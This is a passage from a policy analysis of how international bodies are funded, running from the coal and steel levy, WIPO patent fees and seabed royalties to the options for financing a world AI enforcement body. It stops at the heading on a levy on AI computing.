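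The High Authority could borrow only to lend, not to pay its own staff. It lent to coal and steel firms for new plant and used their repayments to pay its creditors. If the repayments fell short, it could draw first on a reserve and then on the levy, which made it a safe borrower. To build up the reserve, it set the levy close to the ceiling at first, and the rate reached 0.9 per cent in 1953. The following year the United States government lent it $100 million.

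The rate then fell as the industries ran into difficulty, to about 0.35 per cent by the late 1950s and 0.29 per cent in 1991.

### The coal crisis of 1959

From 1958 the Community's mines could not sell all their coal because oil and imported American coal were cheaper. Tens of millions of tonnes piled up at the pits. Belgium's high-cost mines were in the worst trouble. In the spring of 1959 the High Authority proposed to declare a "manifest crisis" under Article 58 of the treaty. A declaration would have allowed it to set a quota for each producer and fine those that exceeded it.

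The High Authority needed the Council's agreement for the plan. A majority of the six governments had to vote in favour, including at least one whose country produced a fifth or more of the Community's coal and steel by value. Only West Germany and France produced that much. Both opposed the plan in May 1959, so it would have failed even if the other four governments had supported it.

West Germany preferred national measures and had already put a duty on imported coal. Charles de Gaulle's government in France did not want a supranational body to decide how much French mines could produce. Neither objection concerned the plan's cost, and the High Authority could not use its secure income to overcome them.

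The High Authority could still act where the treaty did not require governments' consent. At the end of 1959 it partly closed the Belgian coal market to outside suppliers, under an article that required it only to consult the Council. It also used levy money to supplement the pay of Belgian miners on short time. Its own income let it soften the effects of the crisis, but it could not order firms to produce less.

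Twenty years later the governments did agree to quotas, this time for steel. The European Commission, which had taken over the High Authority's work in 1967, declared a manifest crisis in October 1980 with the Council's consent, and the quotas lasted until 1988. But levy income fell with output, and the Commission was now short of money. If the steelworks in the example cuts its output by a fifth, its payment falls from 155,000 to 124,000, and the rate has to rise from 0.31 to about 0.39 per cent to make up the difference. That rate was well under the ceiling, but Maufort writes that the crisis ruled out any increase and also increased the need for spending. Member states and the European Communities' general budget had to contribute.

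### Patent fees at WIPO

A patent is usually valid only in the country that grants it. Under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), which WIPO administers, an inventor can file one international application and keep the right to seek a patent in any of the treaty's 158 member countries. National or regional patent offices still decide whether to grant a patent. The basic fee is 1,330 Swiss francs, plus 15 francs for each page over 30, with a discount of up to 300 francs for filing electronically. With the largest discount, the fee for a 40-page application is 1,180 francs.

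WIPO's *Program of Work and Budget for 2026/27* forecasts income of 945 million francs over the two years. Fees for patents, trade marks and designs make up 96 per cent of this, and patent fees alone make up 76 per cent. Member states' dues come to 35.2 million francs, or 3.7 per cent.

WIPO's largest state contributors are the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain, which each owe 1.14 million francs a year. If the United States withheld its dues for both years, WIPO would lose about 0.24 per cent of its income, whereas the UN's regular budget would lose 22 per cent. In 2014 Congress told the State Department to withhold 15 per cent of US dues to any UN agency that did not protect whistleblowers, and some members of Congress wanted to use this rule against WIPO's management. At the current level of US dues, a 15 per cent cut would cost WIPO about 171,000 francs a year, roughly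 what it earns from 133 patent applications.

Patent fees also support much of WIPO's other work. Of every 100 francs of PCT income, about 50 pay for running the system, 36 for work not directly linked to it, such as advice to developing countries, and 5 for accounting adjustments. The remaining 9 mostly cover shortfalls elsewhere in WIPO, including in the treaties and copyright work that members' dues are meant to fund. That work costs 68.5 million francs but has an income of only 36.2 million, so patent applicants pay for nearly half of it.

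### Does WIPO now depend on large filers?

Applicants from 129 countries used the system in 2025, according to WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026), but more than 78 per cent of applications came from five of them. The application counts below are from WIPO's *International patent applications by origin (PCT System)*. The fees are estimates based on the average of about 1,281 francs per application that the 2026–27 budget implies.

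| Origin of applicants | Applications, 2025 | Share | Estimated fees a year | Government's dues a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 73,718 | 26.7% | 94 million francs | 0.46 million |
| United States | 52,617 | 19.1% | 67 million | 1.14 million |
| Japan | 47,922 | 17.4% | 61 million | 1.14 million |
| South Korea | 25,016 | 9.1% | 32 million | 0.46 million |
| Germany | 16,441 | 6.0% | 21 million | 1.14 million |
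| All others | 60,186 | 21.8% | 77 million | 13.3 million |

Chinese applicants provide about a fifth of WIPO's income, close to the American share of the whole UN system's income in 2024. But this money comes from many firms, universities and inventors, each with its own reasons to file, so the Chinese government cannot stop it as easily as it could stop paying dues. The government does have some influence over the number of applications, since local governments in China subsidised patent filings for years, until Beijing told them to phase the subsidies out.

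The largest filer is the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, which had 7,523 applications published in 2025 (Aimuengheuwa, 2026, *Huawei Outpaces Rivals as Asian Tech Giants Dominate Global Patent Rankings*). At the average fee, these were worth about 9.6 million francs, more than eight times the American government's dues but only 2 per cent of WIPO's yearly income. Huawei could stop using the system, but it would then have to file separately in each country much sooner, before it knew which patents were worth the expense.

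WIPO can therefore risk offending any one company, but it would find it much harder to offend patent applicants as a group, who mostly want a cheap, fast system and patents that remain valuable. Critics have long argued that an agency funded by patent fees is unlikely to tell governments that they need fewer or weaker patents. In 2004 Argentina and Brazil led a group of developing countries that accused WIPO of treating stronger patent protection as good in itself.

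The members' response suggests that paying fees has not ensured that applicants get their way. In 2007 members adopted 45 recommendations, known as the Development Agenda, to give more weight to poorer countries' needs. WIPO now classes 23 per cent of its budget as spending on development, most of which patent applicants pay for. In 2024 members also agreed a treaty that will require applicants to disclose the origin of genetic resources, such as plants, on which their inventions are based. Many companies disliked the idea. However, the treaty took about 25 years to negotiate, and it limits the penalties for failing to disclose. The delay could reflect the influence of the companies that pay WIPO, but the governments of countries with large drug and biotechnology industries had their own reasons to resist.

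Relying on one product is also a financial risk. *WIPO Looks To Diversify Its Revenue Sources From High Dependence On PCT* (New, 2018) reported that WIPO was seeking other income. Patent fees supplied about 75 per cent of its budget in 2017, and it has made little progress in diversifying since then. International patent applications grew by an average of only 0.1 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025. WIPO's current budget assumes 2.8 per cent less income than the previous one, although it plans to spend 3.2 per cent more.

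### What member states still control

WIPO's members have largely given up the power to cut off its income, but they decide how it may spend the money. They approve a budget every two years, most recently in July 2025, according to WIPO's *Results, Budget, Risk and Performance*. They also elect the Director General. Members that belong to the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) set the treaty's fees, so WIPO cannot raise them on its own to fund more work. The current fee schedule dates from July 2008.

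The United States has used the budget talks to object to how WIPO spends patent fees. Intellectual Property Watch (2017) describes its complaint about the Lisbon system, which protects product names linked to a place, such as those of cheeses and wines. The United States opposed a treaty that expanded this system and argued that patent and trade mark fees should not cover its losses. Those fees still cover the losses, which are expected to be about 3.3 million francs in 2026–27, when the Lisbon system's own fees are expected to bring in 250,000 francs.

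In their budget committee's first review of the 2026–27 budget, members agreed on modest changes. For example, they moved three performance indicators to another part of the document and added information about the Lisbon system. Izquierdo's *No Breakthroughs at WIPO* describes a later session that ended in deadlock over larger issues, including budget transparency and the participation of Indigenous peoples.

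Deadlock does less harm to WIPO than to a body that needs its members' money. If members cannot agree on a new budget, the previous one continues under WIPO's treaties, and fees keep arriving. The budget can also rise by about 342,000 francs for every 1,000 patent applications above the forecast, under a formula that members approved in 2007. A state that wants to change WIPO's work has to persuade other members, because refusing to agree mostly preserves what WIPO already does.

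### Who pays for the seabed regulator

The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, controls mineral activity on the seabed beyond national waters. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares this seabed the common heritage of humankind. Companies want to collect seabed nodules that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts but has not yet approved commercial mining.

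The convention's drafters expected mining to pay for the Authority. Until the Authority has enough other income, its members must cover its administrative costs through assessed contributions, and they still do so more than 30 years after it opened. In May 2026 the Secretary-General proposed a budget of $37.9 million for 2027 and 2028 (International Seabed Authority, 2026). Members' assessed contributions would provide $31.4 million, the European Union $0.3 million, and annual charges on contractors $6.2 million, or 16 per cent. Those charges work out at $100,000 a year for each of the 31 contracts.

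The proposed budget is 43 per cent larger than the one for 2025 and 2026. Much of the increase would pay for more staff and better financial systems to prepare the Authority to regulate mining. The Secretary-General argues that "institutional readiness must precede revenue flows", so governments would be paying for a regulator before the mining industry exists.

Royalties could change the Authority's finances quickly. Members have not agreed a rate, but one option they have discussed for nodules would start at 2 per cent of the value of the metal and later rise to 6 per cent. At 2 per cent, a single mine producing metal worth $1 billion a year would pay $20 million, more than the Authority's proposed annual budget of about $19 million. At 6 per cent, it would pay $60 million.

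### Does the Authority gain from approving mining?

Environmental campaigners argue that a body that expects to live on royalties has a reason to approve mining it ought to restrict or refuse. They also accuse the Authority of being too close to mining companies. In the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), the group's representative Alejandro Olivera says that the companies were already putting "inappropriate pressure" on the Authority before the United States began to support them. More than 40 governments have taken positions against mining in international waters until scientists know more about its risks.

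The Authority's officials have replied that member governments decide whether to allow mining and that staff have no vote. The convention requires the Authority both to organise mining and to protect the marine environment, so preparing for mining is part of its job. Royalties are meant to benefit humankind as a whole. They would first pay the Authority's administrative costs, and members would decide how to share the rest.

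The reply is right about who votes, but staff influence what governments vote on. They draft documents, write budgets and advise the experts who review applications. In the proposed budget, they tell members that they can embrace the coming changes "with confidence and enthusiasm", an odd tone for a regulator whose members disagree about whether the industry should exist. But the budget would also pay for staff to check companies' compliance and environmental performance, and without preparation the regulator could not control mining if members allowed it.

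Most governments would gain little from the royalties. If the mine in the example paid $60 million and the Authority kept $19 million, the remaining $41 million, split equally among roughly 170 members, would give each about $240,000. States that sponsor mining companies have more to gain, because they can negotiate separate payments from those companies. The Authority's staff would also benefit, since their budget would no longer depend on members' dues.

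The convention gives the Authority another direct interest in mining through the Enterprise, an arm of the Authority that would mine the seabed on behalf of humankind. The Enterprise is still a small office, and the proposed budget gives it about $1 million over two years. If it ever becomes a mining business, the Authority will both regulate seabed mining and carry it out.

The voting rules would favour approval of mining plans even if the Authority had no financial interest in them. If the Authority's expert commission recommends a plan, the 36-member Council must approve it unless two-thirds of those voting reject it, including a majority in each of several groups of states. One group consists of four of the countries that have invested most in seabed mining, so two of them could block a rejection that every other member of the Council supported. Replacing royalties with dues would leave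 this rule in place.

### The position in 2026

So far the Authority has not acted as if it urgently needed royalties. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that its Council met in July 2026 and again delayed the rules that commercial mining would need. The Council also extended a disputed exploration contract, so the outcome did not entirely favour mining's opponents.

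Two of the Authority's contractors, NORI and TOML, are also suing it. Both are subsidiaries of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, and theirs is the first contentious case before the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes it as the first judicial test of the limits of the Authority's discretion.

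At $100,000 per contract, these two firms' charges would make up only about 1 per cent of the Authority's proposed annual income. The Authority can easily afford to fight them because states pay most of its costs. This could change if one company opened the first mine and became the only source of royalties. In the example, that company could cover the whole budget, and it would then provide a larger share of the Authority's income than the United States has ever provided of the UN's. If the Authority suspended the company's licence, it would have to ask governments for $19 million that they had stopped expecting to pay.

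Companies may also be able to mine without the Authority. Mathlouthi (2026) explains in *The plume carries no flag* that the United States, which never ratified the convention, has begun to license commercial mining in the Pacific under its own law. Mathlouthi argues that customary international law still obliges the United States to prevent pollution and to assess mining's environmental effects beforehand, and points out that sediment clouds will not stop at the edge of a licensed area. The Authority could therefore have to deal with damage from a mine that pays it nothing.

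If the Authority sets strict rules or high royalties, a company can put pressure on it by threatening to apply to Washington for a licence instead. That threat would be stronger if the Authority depended on royalties, because it would lose income as well as control. A coal firm in the 1950s could not make a similar threat, because it could not move its mine out of the Community.

### A stake in the activity continuing

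Income from a regulated activity frees a body from relying on national treasuries, but it also gives the body a reason to want that activity to continue. The strength of this reason depends partly on what the body charges for. Suppose a regulator receives 100 applications, approves 80 and charges 1 for each. If applicants pay when they apply, it collects 100 whatever it decides. If only approved applicants pay, it forgoes 20 by refusing the rest. If they pay a share of what they produce, every later restriction on output also reduces its income.

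| Charge | What triggers payment | Who sets the rate | What the body loses by restricting the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and steel levy | Production | The High Authority, up to 1 per cent | Income from the lost output |
| WIPO's patent fees | An application, whether or not an office grants the patent | PCT member states | Little from refusals by national offices; more if fewer inventors apply |
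| Seabed exploration charges | Holding a contract | The Authority's members | The yearly charge on each contract it ends |
| Seabed royalties | Commercial mining | The Authority's members, who have not agreed a rate | All royalties from a mine it refuses or closes |

Seabed royalties create the strongest conflict of interest because the Authority would earn them only by allowing mining, and perhaps from very few companies. The conflict should weaken once royalties cover the Authority's costs, since members would decide what happens to the surplus. The temptation to approve a mine is therefore likely to be strongest for the first one, when the Authority also knows least about the damage mining does.

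A financial interest in production does not always determine what officials do. In 1959 the High Authority asked for the power to limit coal production, although it taxed every tonne. It had a reserve to draw on, and it could raise the levy well above 0.35 per cent without the Council's permission. It also expected weak sales with or without quotas, so the quotas might not have cost it much. A regulator with no savings, overseeing a profitable industry, would have more to lose by ordering a cut. The same would be true of an AI enforcer that was funded by a levy on computing and had to order a halt.

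Charging only for the cost of supervision reduces the problem. When a state destroys its last chemical weapons, for example, the OPCW loses the payments for inspecting them but no longer has to do the inspections. The problem is greater when the income also pays for other work. WIPO relies on patent fees to support its copyright work and its help for developing countries, so a fall in patent applications would threaten those programmes too. The people who run them and the countries that benefit from them therefore also have an interest in more patent applications.

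The coal and steel community's income eventually stopped depending on production. The community stopped collecting the levy at the start of 1998 because it had saved enough to last until the treaty expired in July 2002. Member states then put the remaining assets into a fund that pays for coal and steel research from its investment income. That income does not depend on any particular mine or steelworks staying open, but the fund exists only because governments had let the community build up a surplus.

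## What proposals for a world enforcement body say about its funding

People who propose a world enforcement body can choose how to fund it without first persuading a government to pay. In 1958 two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, proposed a disarmament authority that would receive its own share of national taxes. Curl (2024) complains in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* that designers of AI organisations, by contrast, often ignore funding, even though some of their plans would cost more than $100 billion.

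### Taxes for a disarmed world

Clark and Sohn's *World Peace Through World Law* proposes rewriting the UN Charter. According to Baratta's *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, states would give up their armed forces over ten years, leaving a UN peace force as the only army. The world's people would elect the General Assembly, and an Executive Council without vetoes would replace the Security Council. World courts could try anyone who broke the disarmament laws, including heads of government.

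The peace force Clark and Sohn proposed would have had 200,000 to 300,000 full-time soldiers and cost about $9 billion a year at early 1960s prices. They also wanted a World Development Authority, with perhaps $25 billion a year for poorer countries, and about $2 billion for the UN's other work. The total of $36 billion was 72 times what the UN system was then spending, but only about a third of world arms spending, so states that disarmed could pay for it and still save money.

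The Assembly would adopt a budget each year and divide the cost among the member states. Each state would pay in proportion to what remained of its national product after a fixed amount was deducted for each inhabitant. That amount would be between 50 and 90 per cent of the average product per person in the ten poorest member states.

Suppose the average product per person in the ten poorest states is 400 and the Assembly sets the deduction at 300 per person. A rich country with 10 million people and a product of 40,000 per person subtracts 3 billion from 400 billion. A poor country with 100 million people and a product of 600 per person subtracts 30 billion from 60 billion. If these two countries shared a budget, the poor one would pay 7 per cent of it, compared with 13 per cent without the deduction.

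The plan also capped each state's payments at 2.5 per cent of its national product in any year. *The Trajectory of an Idea from Lorimer to Brandt* (Frankman, 1996) gives a worldwide ceiling of 2 per cent of gross world product. On world income in 2017, that would have been about $1.6 trillion, more than twenty times what the whole UN system received in 2024.

National tax offices would collect the money, so the UN would not need its own tax collectors. According to Frankman, each state would assign to the UN all or part of its existing income, excise, import or export taxes. *A New United Nations Funding Mechanism* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) says that Clark and Sohn did not specify the domestic sources. Both accounts can be correct if the plan listed the kinds of tax that would qualify and let each government choose among them.

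### Why not ordinary dues?

Clark and Sohn thought a body responsible for keeping the peace needed a large and reliable income. Under the existing Charter, a state that lost a vote on a peacekeeping force could refuse to pay for it, as the Soviet Union was already doing with the force in Egypt. Abolishing the veto in the Security Council would achieve less if large contributors could still block operations by withholding money. Clark and Sohn therefore wanted to write the revenue system into the Charter. Members would still argue every year about what to spend, but the Charter would already oblige them to pay.

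The money would still pass through national treasuries, which governments could order to stop the transfers. Clark and Sohn's best protection against this was disarmament, because a government that defied the UN would have no army. Without disarmament, their taxes would look more like ordinary dues calculated with a better formula.

Lopez-Claros and colleagues applied the formula to population and income figures for 2016 and compared the results with the UN scale then in force.

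| State | UN scale, 2016–18 | Clark and Sohn's formula |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | 25.4% |
| China | 7.9% | 14.8% |
| Japan | 9.7% | 6.7% |
| Germany | 6.4% | 4.7% |
| India | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| Malawi | 0.002% | 0.00005% |

The formula would therefore have made the UN more dependent on its largest payer. Clark and Sohn capped each state's payment as a share of its national product, but not as a share of the UN budget. They were trying to stop states from withholding money, which is a different protection from having many payers of similar size.

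Their plan briefly seemed more achievable than it does now. In September 1961 American and Soviet negotiators agreed on principles for general disarmament, including an international organisation whose inspections no state could veto. Baratta blames the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's assassination and the Vietnam War for the later loss of interest.

Lopez-Claros and colleagues favour simpler ways to fund a stronger UN. Charging every state 0.1 per cent of its national income, with no discounts or maximum share, would have raised about $80 billion in 2017. They would also weight votes in the General Assembly, because they think equal votes drove large contributors towards earmarking.

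They also recommend the European Union's system, in which member states pass on customs duties, a payment linked to value-added tax and a percentage of national income. In their view, making these payments automatic prevents governments from withholding money when they dislike a policy. But courts, a single market and large payments from the common budget also bind EU members together, so the tax rules may only partly explain why governments keep paying.

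Any such plan would meet resistance in Washington. Lopez-Claros and colleagues report that the United States has used disputes over dues to extract promises from the UN, including that it would not create a standing army or even discuss "international taxes". Those two promises would rule out most of what Clark and Sohn wanted.

### Other taxes that a world body might collect

The idea of a tax for a world government is older than the UN. Frankman traces it to James Lorimer, a Scottish jurist who proposed in 1884 that each state should tax its citizens in proportion to the number of representatives it sent to an international legislature. During the Second World War the lawyer Wilfred Jenks suggested taxing the profits of international banks, airlines and canals, which could not operate without a stable international order. In 1964 an American study commission proposed giving the UN a small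 part of the fees for international mail, passports and visas.

In 1976 the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq suggested a 10 per cent tax on arms spending to raise money for poorer countries. If a disarmament agency were funded by such a tax, it would lose income whenever states disarmed, though it might also have fewer weapons to inspect.

John Stoessinger and his colleagues reviewed many of these ideas in 1964 and concluded that states tend to claim any resource that promises revenue, leaving a world body with whatever nobody else wants. The law of the sea negotiations of the 1970s supported this conclusion. As Frankman describes, governments declared the deep seabed the common heritage of humankind but gave coastal states exclusive rights to large areas of ocean nearer the shore.

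### What an AI organisation might cost

Curl, then a law student at Harvard, reviewed the budgets of 20 international organisations to estimate what a new one for AI would cost. The budgets ranged from $10 million a year for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research, to $3 billion for the International Space Station. He grouped the organisations by function and gave a cost range for an AI organisation of each kind.

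| Function | Estimated cost a year |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5 million to $50 million |
| Coordinating national policies | $50 million to $500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50 million to $500 million |
| Managing systemic risks and responding to crises | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion |
| Sharing the benefits of AI | $1 billion to $10 billion |

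The upper end of a range is usually ten times the lower end, because the estimates are based on comparisons with existing bodies, not on budgets for particular staff and equipment. The IAEA's €172 million for inspections falls within the range for enforcement. An AI enforcer could cost more if it had to monitor many data centres continuously, or less if chips could report their own use.

Even the highest estimate of enforcement costs is much less than AI companies spend on data centres. Curl doubted that money is the main obstacle. Many companies and governments develop AI, so checking them all would be harder than checking the few states with nuclear weapons programmes. An enforcer could concentrate on the most capable models, which he thought only about 40 companies could build. But the cost of compliance might then keep smaller competitors out.

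An enforcement body could instead track the hardware. This would be easier because firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the supply chain for advanced chips. But that dominance also gives the three countries less reason to share control, even with a well-funded body, because they can already set standards and restrict exports themselves.

Curl is similarly cautious about a scientific body. The IPCC is cheap because scientists volunteer, and it publishes its main reports every five to seven years. AI changes too fast for that schedule, so an equivalent body for AI would have to pay its experts. But paying more experts may not help much if the future of AI is hard to predict.

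Governments have so far preferred to fund national institutes that test AI models. Curl puts the British institute's 2024 budget at £100 million (about $132 million) and the American institute's at $10 million. These institutes are easy to set up because each government can decide its own institute's budget and tasks without other countries' agreement. But the government can also cut that budget or redirect the institute's work, and rival countries have little reason to trust its findings.

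### Curl's five principles

Curl's first principle is that dues should reflect what members gain from the organisation. He cites the International Maritime Organization, which bases dues on members' fleets, and the World Trade Organization, which bases them on members' shares of trade. An AI research centre might charge each country according to how many of the centre's researchers came from there. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, Italians made up 16.1 per cent of personnel and Germans 9.3 per cent, so under this rule Italy would pay more than Germany despite its smaller economy. Curl would cap each state's dues and suggests separating dues from voting rights.

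This principle is harder to apply to an enforcer, and Curl does not work out a formula for doing so. The obvious states to charge most would be those with the largest AI industries, but they would also bear most of the restrictions, while much of the benefit from fewer accidents and less misuse would go to everyone.

Curl also wants dues to be flexible for members in financial difficulty but enforced with penalties for the rest. When Greece could not afford its CERN dues during its debt crisis in 2011, CERN temporarily suspended the dues and let Greece remain a member. An AI organisation would need reserves to do the same. For members that refuse to pay, he suggests withdrawing benefits such as scientific reports, model evaluations, emergency help or computing power. This could be a stronger penalty than losing a vote, but it would have less effect on a country that already had the best models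 and most of the computing power.

The most relevant principle for an enforcer is that it should be able to do its core work even if all voluntary contributions stopped. Curl expects an AI organisation to upset its members, particularly the United States and China, because each would object to decisions that seemed to favour the other. He would therefore fund essential work from dues and the organisation's own income, and use voluntary contributions only for extras such as one-off reports.

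His example is the claim that WHO was slow to declare an emergency in 2020 because it feared losing China's voluntary contributions, but those contributions were small. The principle does not depend on this example, though dues would protect core work only if those who owed the most paid them.

Curl would allow some earmarked gifts under formal rules, and adopts three such rules from Daugirdas. Each project should have a minimum number of donors, no donor should supply more than a set percentage of a programme's budget, and the organisation should define in advance which restrictions donors may attach. For example, a donor might be allowed to give money for vaccines but not to require that they be made in its own country.

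An AI organisation should earn some of its own income. The International Organization for Standardization received nearly a third of its revenue in 2023 from royalties on the sale of standards. The UN's telecommunications agency expected to get 20.9 per cent of its 2024 budget from publications, filing fees and similar charges.

Curl proposes that an AI enforcement body raise money by charging companies for compulsory audits. He assumes that 45 companies could build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other AI products rely. Each would pay about $200,000 a year, for a total of $9 million, which he rounds up to $10 million. This income would cover 18 per cent of the cost of the cheapest enforcement body in his range and less than 2 per cent of the cost of the most expensive. States would have to pass laws requiring the audits.

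The fee could probably be much higher. Curl notes that companies listed on American stock exchanges spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on financial reporting. If 45 AI companies each paid that much, they would provide $99 million a year, about twice his lowest figure for enforcement but only a fifth of his highest.

### A global fund that would not pay for enforcement

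The most detailed official plan for international AI funding is meant to help countries use AI, not to pay for enforcement. In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a Global Fund for AI to support countries that lack the necessary skills, data and computing power. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General for ways to pay for such work, and he responded with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

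He suggested an initial $1 billion to $3 billion to help a group of the least prepared countries over two to four years. The money would pay for basic computing, data, training and national AI strategies. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members had no such strategy, including 84 per cent of the least developed countries. Some of the training could help governments write and apply their own AI rules, but the fund would not inspect companies or enforce international limits.

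All contributions would be voluntary. Governments and charitable foundations would provide most of the money, and development banks could add loans. The Secretary-General also suggested that large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. To raise $1 billion a year, they would need to apply the lower rate to $10 trillion of transactions or the higher rate to $2 trillion.

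He models these small charges on the airline ticket levy that supports Unitaid, a global health agency, and has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006. The comparison is imperfect because passengers have to pay the levy where governments impose it, whereas a technology company could stop donating at any time.

Another option would make donors' promises harder to withdraw. Governments that support Gavi, the vaccine alliance, have made legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. The World Bank, acting as treasury manager, sells bonds to investors against those pledges. Gavi gets the money immediately, and the governments' later payments go to the bondholders. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in their first five years. The Secretary-General proposes similar bonds for AI development. A government that broke its pledge would be failing to pay a debt investors relied on, which would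 probably embarrass it more than cutting an ordinary grant.

Donors would sit on the Global Fund's steering committee with UN agencies and other groups, including representatives of the countries receiving help. Independent experts would assess projects, and a separate advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". The fund would publish its contributions and decisions. These protections are sensible for a fund that gives money away, but an enforcer would need more, because some of its donors would be the companies and governments it had to judge.

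### Access to chips, and money from an AI company

Some proposals for an AI enforcement body use access to chips to persuade states to join. An International AI Agency would check that each member regulated advanced AI properly, and a Secure Chips Agreement would stop states without the agency's certificate from importing advanced chips. This would give governments a strong reason to join and follow the rules, but it would not in itself fund the inspections. The agency could, however, make payment of dues a condition of the certificate. Losing the certificate would matter less to countries that make their own advanced chips.

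*An IAEA for AI*, an open letter published on a personal website in June 2026, asks Anthropic to put up about $1 billion to start an International AI Verification Agency. Its author drafted it with Anthropic's AI model Claude and addressed it to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had argued that the world might need a way to verify a slowdown in AI development.

The proposed agency would be a treaty body with its own statute, independent of the Security Council. It would check how much computing power developers used for large training runs, with chips that could confirm the amount without revealing the model or its data. Its first task would be to commission the verification method, because building a trusted institution is expected to take longer than developing the technology.

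The letter acknowledges that a company should not control its own inspector, and compares the danger with concern about the Gates Foundation's position at WHO. It offers two safeguards. A third party would hold Anthropic's money in escrow until a set number of other contributors had joined. Developers would also have to contribute before the agency recognised them as legitimate builders of the most advanced AI, so that companies wanting this status would share the cost.

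Under these safeguards, Anthropic could still be the dominant donor, though not the only one. According to the letter, broad contributions would make dominance by one donor "structurally impossible", but if ten other companies each gave $20 million, Anthropic would still have provided 83 per cent of the money. To prevent this, the agency would need a limit on each donor's share or a minimum size for the matching gifts, and the letter specifies neither.

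A developer would also have little reason to pay for recognition unless governments, customers or investors treated unrecognised companies differently. Even then, the agency might hesitate to withdraw recognition from a large contributor if doing so would end that company's payments.

The letter says little about how the agency would be funded after the first gift. At Curl's estimates of enforcement costs, $1 billion would last between 2 and 20 years. The letter calls for states to join by treaty but does not say whether they would pay dues, how much developers would pay after the first round, or who would set the amounts. Those terms would matter more as the first gift ran out, and by then the agency might already have had to report on the company that gave the money.

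## Ways to fund a world AI enforcer, put to the same tests

Governments could fund an AI enforcer in five main ways. They could pay dues on a scale like the UN's, with a cap on the largest share. They could rely on gifts from states, AI companies and charitable foundations. They could let the enforcer collect a levy on large-scale AI computing, or let it charge companies for audits and licences. Or they could pay upfront into an endowment whose investment returns would cover the yearly costs.

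The experience of existing bodies suggests testing each design against four things that could happen: the largest payer stops paying, a payer under investigation threatens to stop, the enforcer's own limits shrink the activity that its income depends on, or the enforcer abuses its power and its members need a way to stop it. Preparing for the last makes it harder to prepare for the others, because income that protects an enforcer from its payers also protects it when it abuses its power.

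### An illustrative budget

Suppose, for illustration, that the enforcer spends $500 million a year, the top of Curl's range for enforcing standards, and keeps three months' spending, or $125 million, in reserve. If some payers stop and the rest pay on time, the number of months the reserve lasts is three divided by the share of income lost. If a state that provides 22 per cent of income stops paying, it leaves a gap of $110 million a year, and the reserve lasts about 13.6 months.

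Under a levy on computing, each country's share of the funding would depend on how much of the world's AI computing power it hosts. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

| Who stops paying | Share of income | Yearly gap | Reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state at the UN's maximum rate | 22% | $110 million | 13.6 months |
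| The United States and China, at their UN rates | 42% | $210 million | 7.1 months |
| A donor that gives two-fifths of the budget | 40% | $200 million | 7.5 months |
| The United States, blocking a levy on computing | 72% | $360 million | 4.2 months |
| One of 45 companies that pay equal fees | 2.2% | $11 million | More than 11 years |
| Every payer | 100% | $500 million | 3 months |

If a member paying 22 per cent of the budget stopped paying, the enforcer could still finish a nine-month investigation before its money ran out, but it could not if the United States blocked a levy. A larger reserve would help in both cases, but it would also let the enforcer keep operating longer after its members had turned against it.

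### Dues with a cap

Dues on a UN-type scale follow national income, so they would hardly change if the enforcer halted a large part of AI development. They would protect the enforcer much less against pressure from a large payer. The United States and China, the two biggest contributors on the UN scale, are also the countries whose companies the enforcer would most need to inspect. Either would break a treaty by withholding its dues, but the campaign against José Bustani at the OPCW showed that threatening to withhold dues can be useful to a state even when the law forbids it to carry out the threat.

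A lower cap would weaken the threat. If no state could pay more than 10 per cent, losing one would leave a gap of at most $50 million a year, which the reserve could cover for two and a half years. But the combined American and Chinese share would fall by 22 percentage points, and the other members would have to pay about 38 per cent more, so a state that owed $5 million would now owe $6.9 million. Smaller members might reasonably object to subsidising the two countries that gain most from AI and could easily afford to pay more.

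Dues give members a regular, collective say because every budget needs their approval. A majority that has lost confidence in the enforcer can cut its budget without any member breaking a promise.

### Gifts from states, companies and foundations

Gifts could start sooner than the other kinds of funding. Daugirdas points out that voluntary money can arrive quickly in a crisis and can make an organisation less vulnerable to members that withhold their dues. A few governments could pay for an enforcer's first inspectors while others were still ratifying the treaty.

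However, a donor can stop giving at any time without breaking a rule or giving a reason. If an AI company supplied two-fifths of the budget, the director would know, without being told, that investigating the company might lose the enforcer that money. The company's gifts would also probably shrink if the enforcer's limits hurt its business.

The UN Environment Programme has tried to make voluntary contributions more like dues by suggesting an amount for each state. According to Daugirdas, the aim was to attract a wider range of donors and raise more money without earmarks. This worked at first but less well later. For an AI enforcer, a suggested amount would do little to keep a government paying if it were angry about an inspection.

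Under gift funding, every donor is free to leave, but one determined donor could keep an abusive enforcer going after all the others had gone. An AI enforcer with two donors as dominant as Qatar and Saudi Arabia were at the UN's counter-terrorism office could ignore most of its members.

### A levy on AI computing

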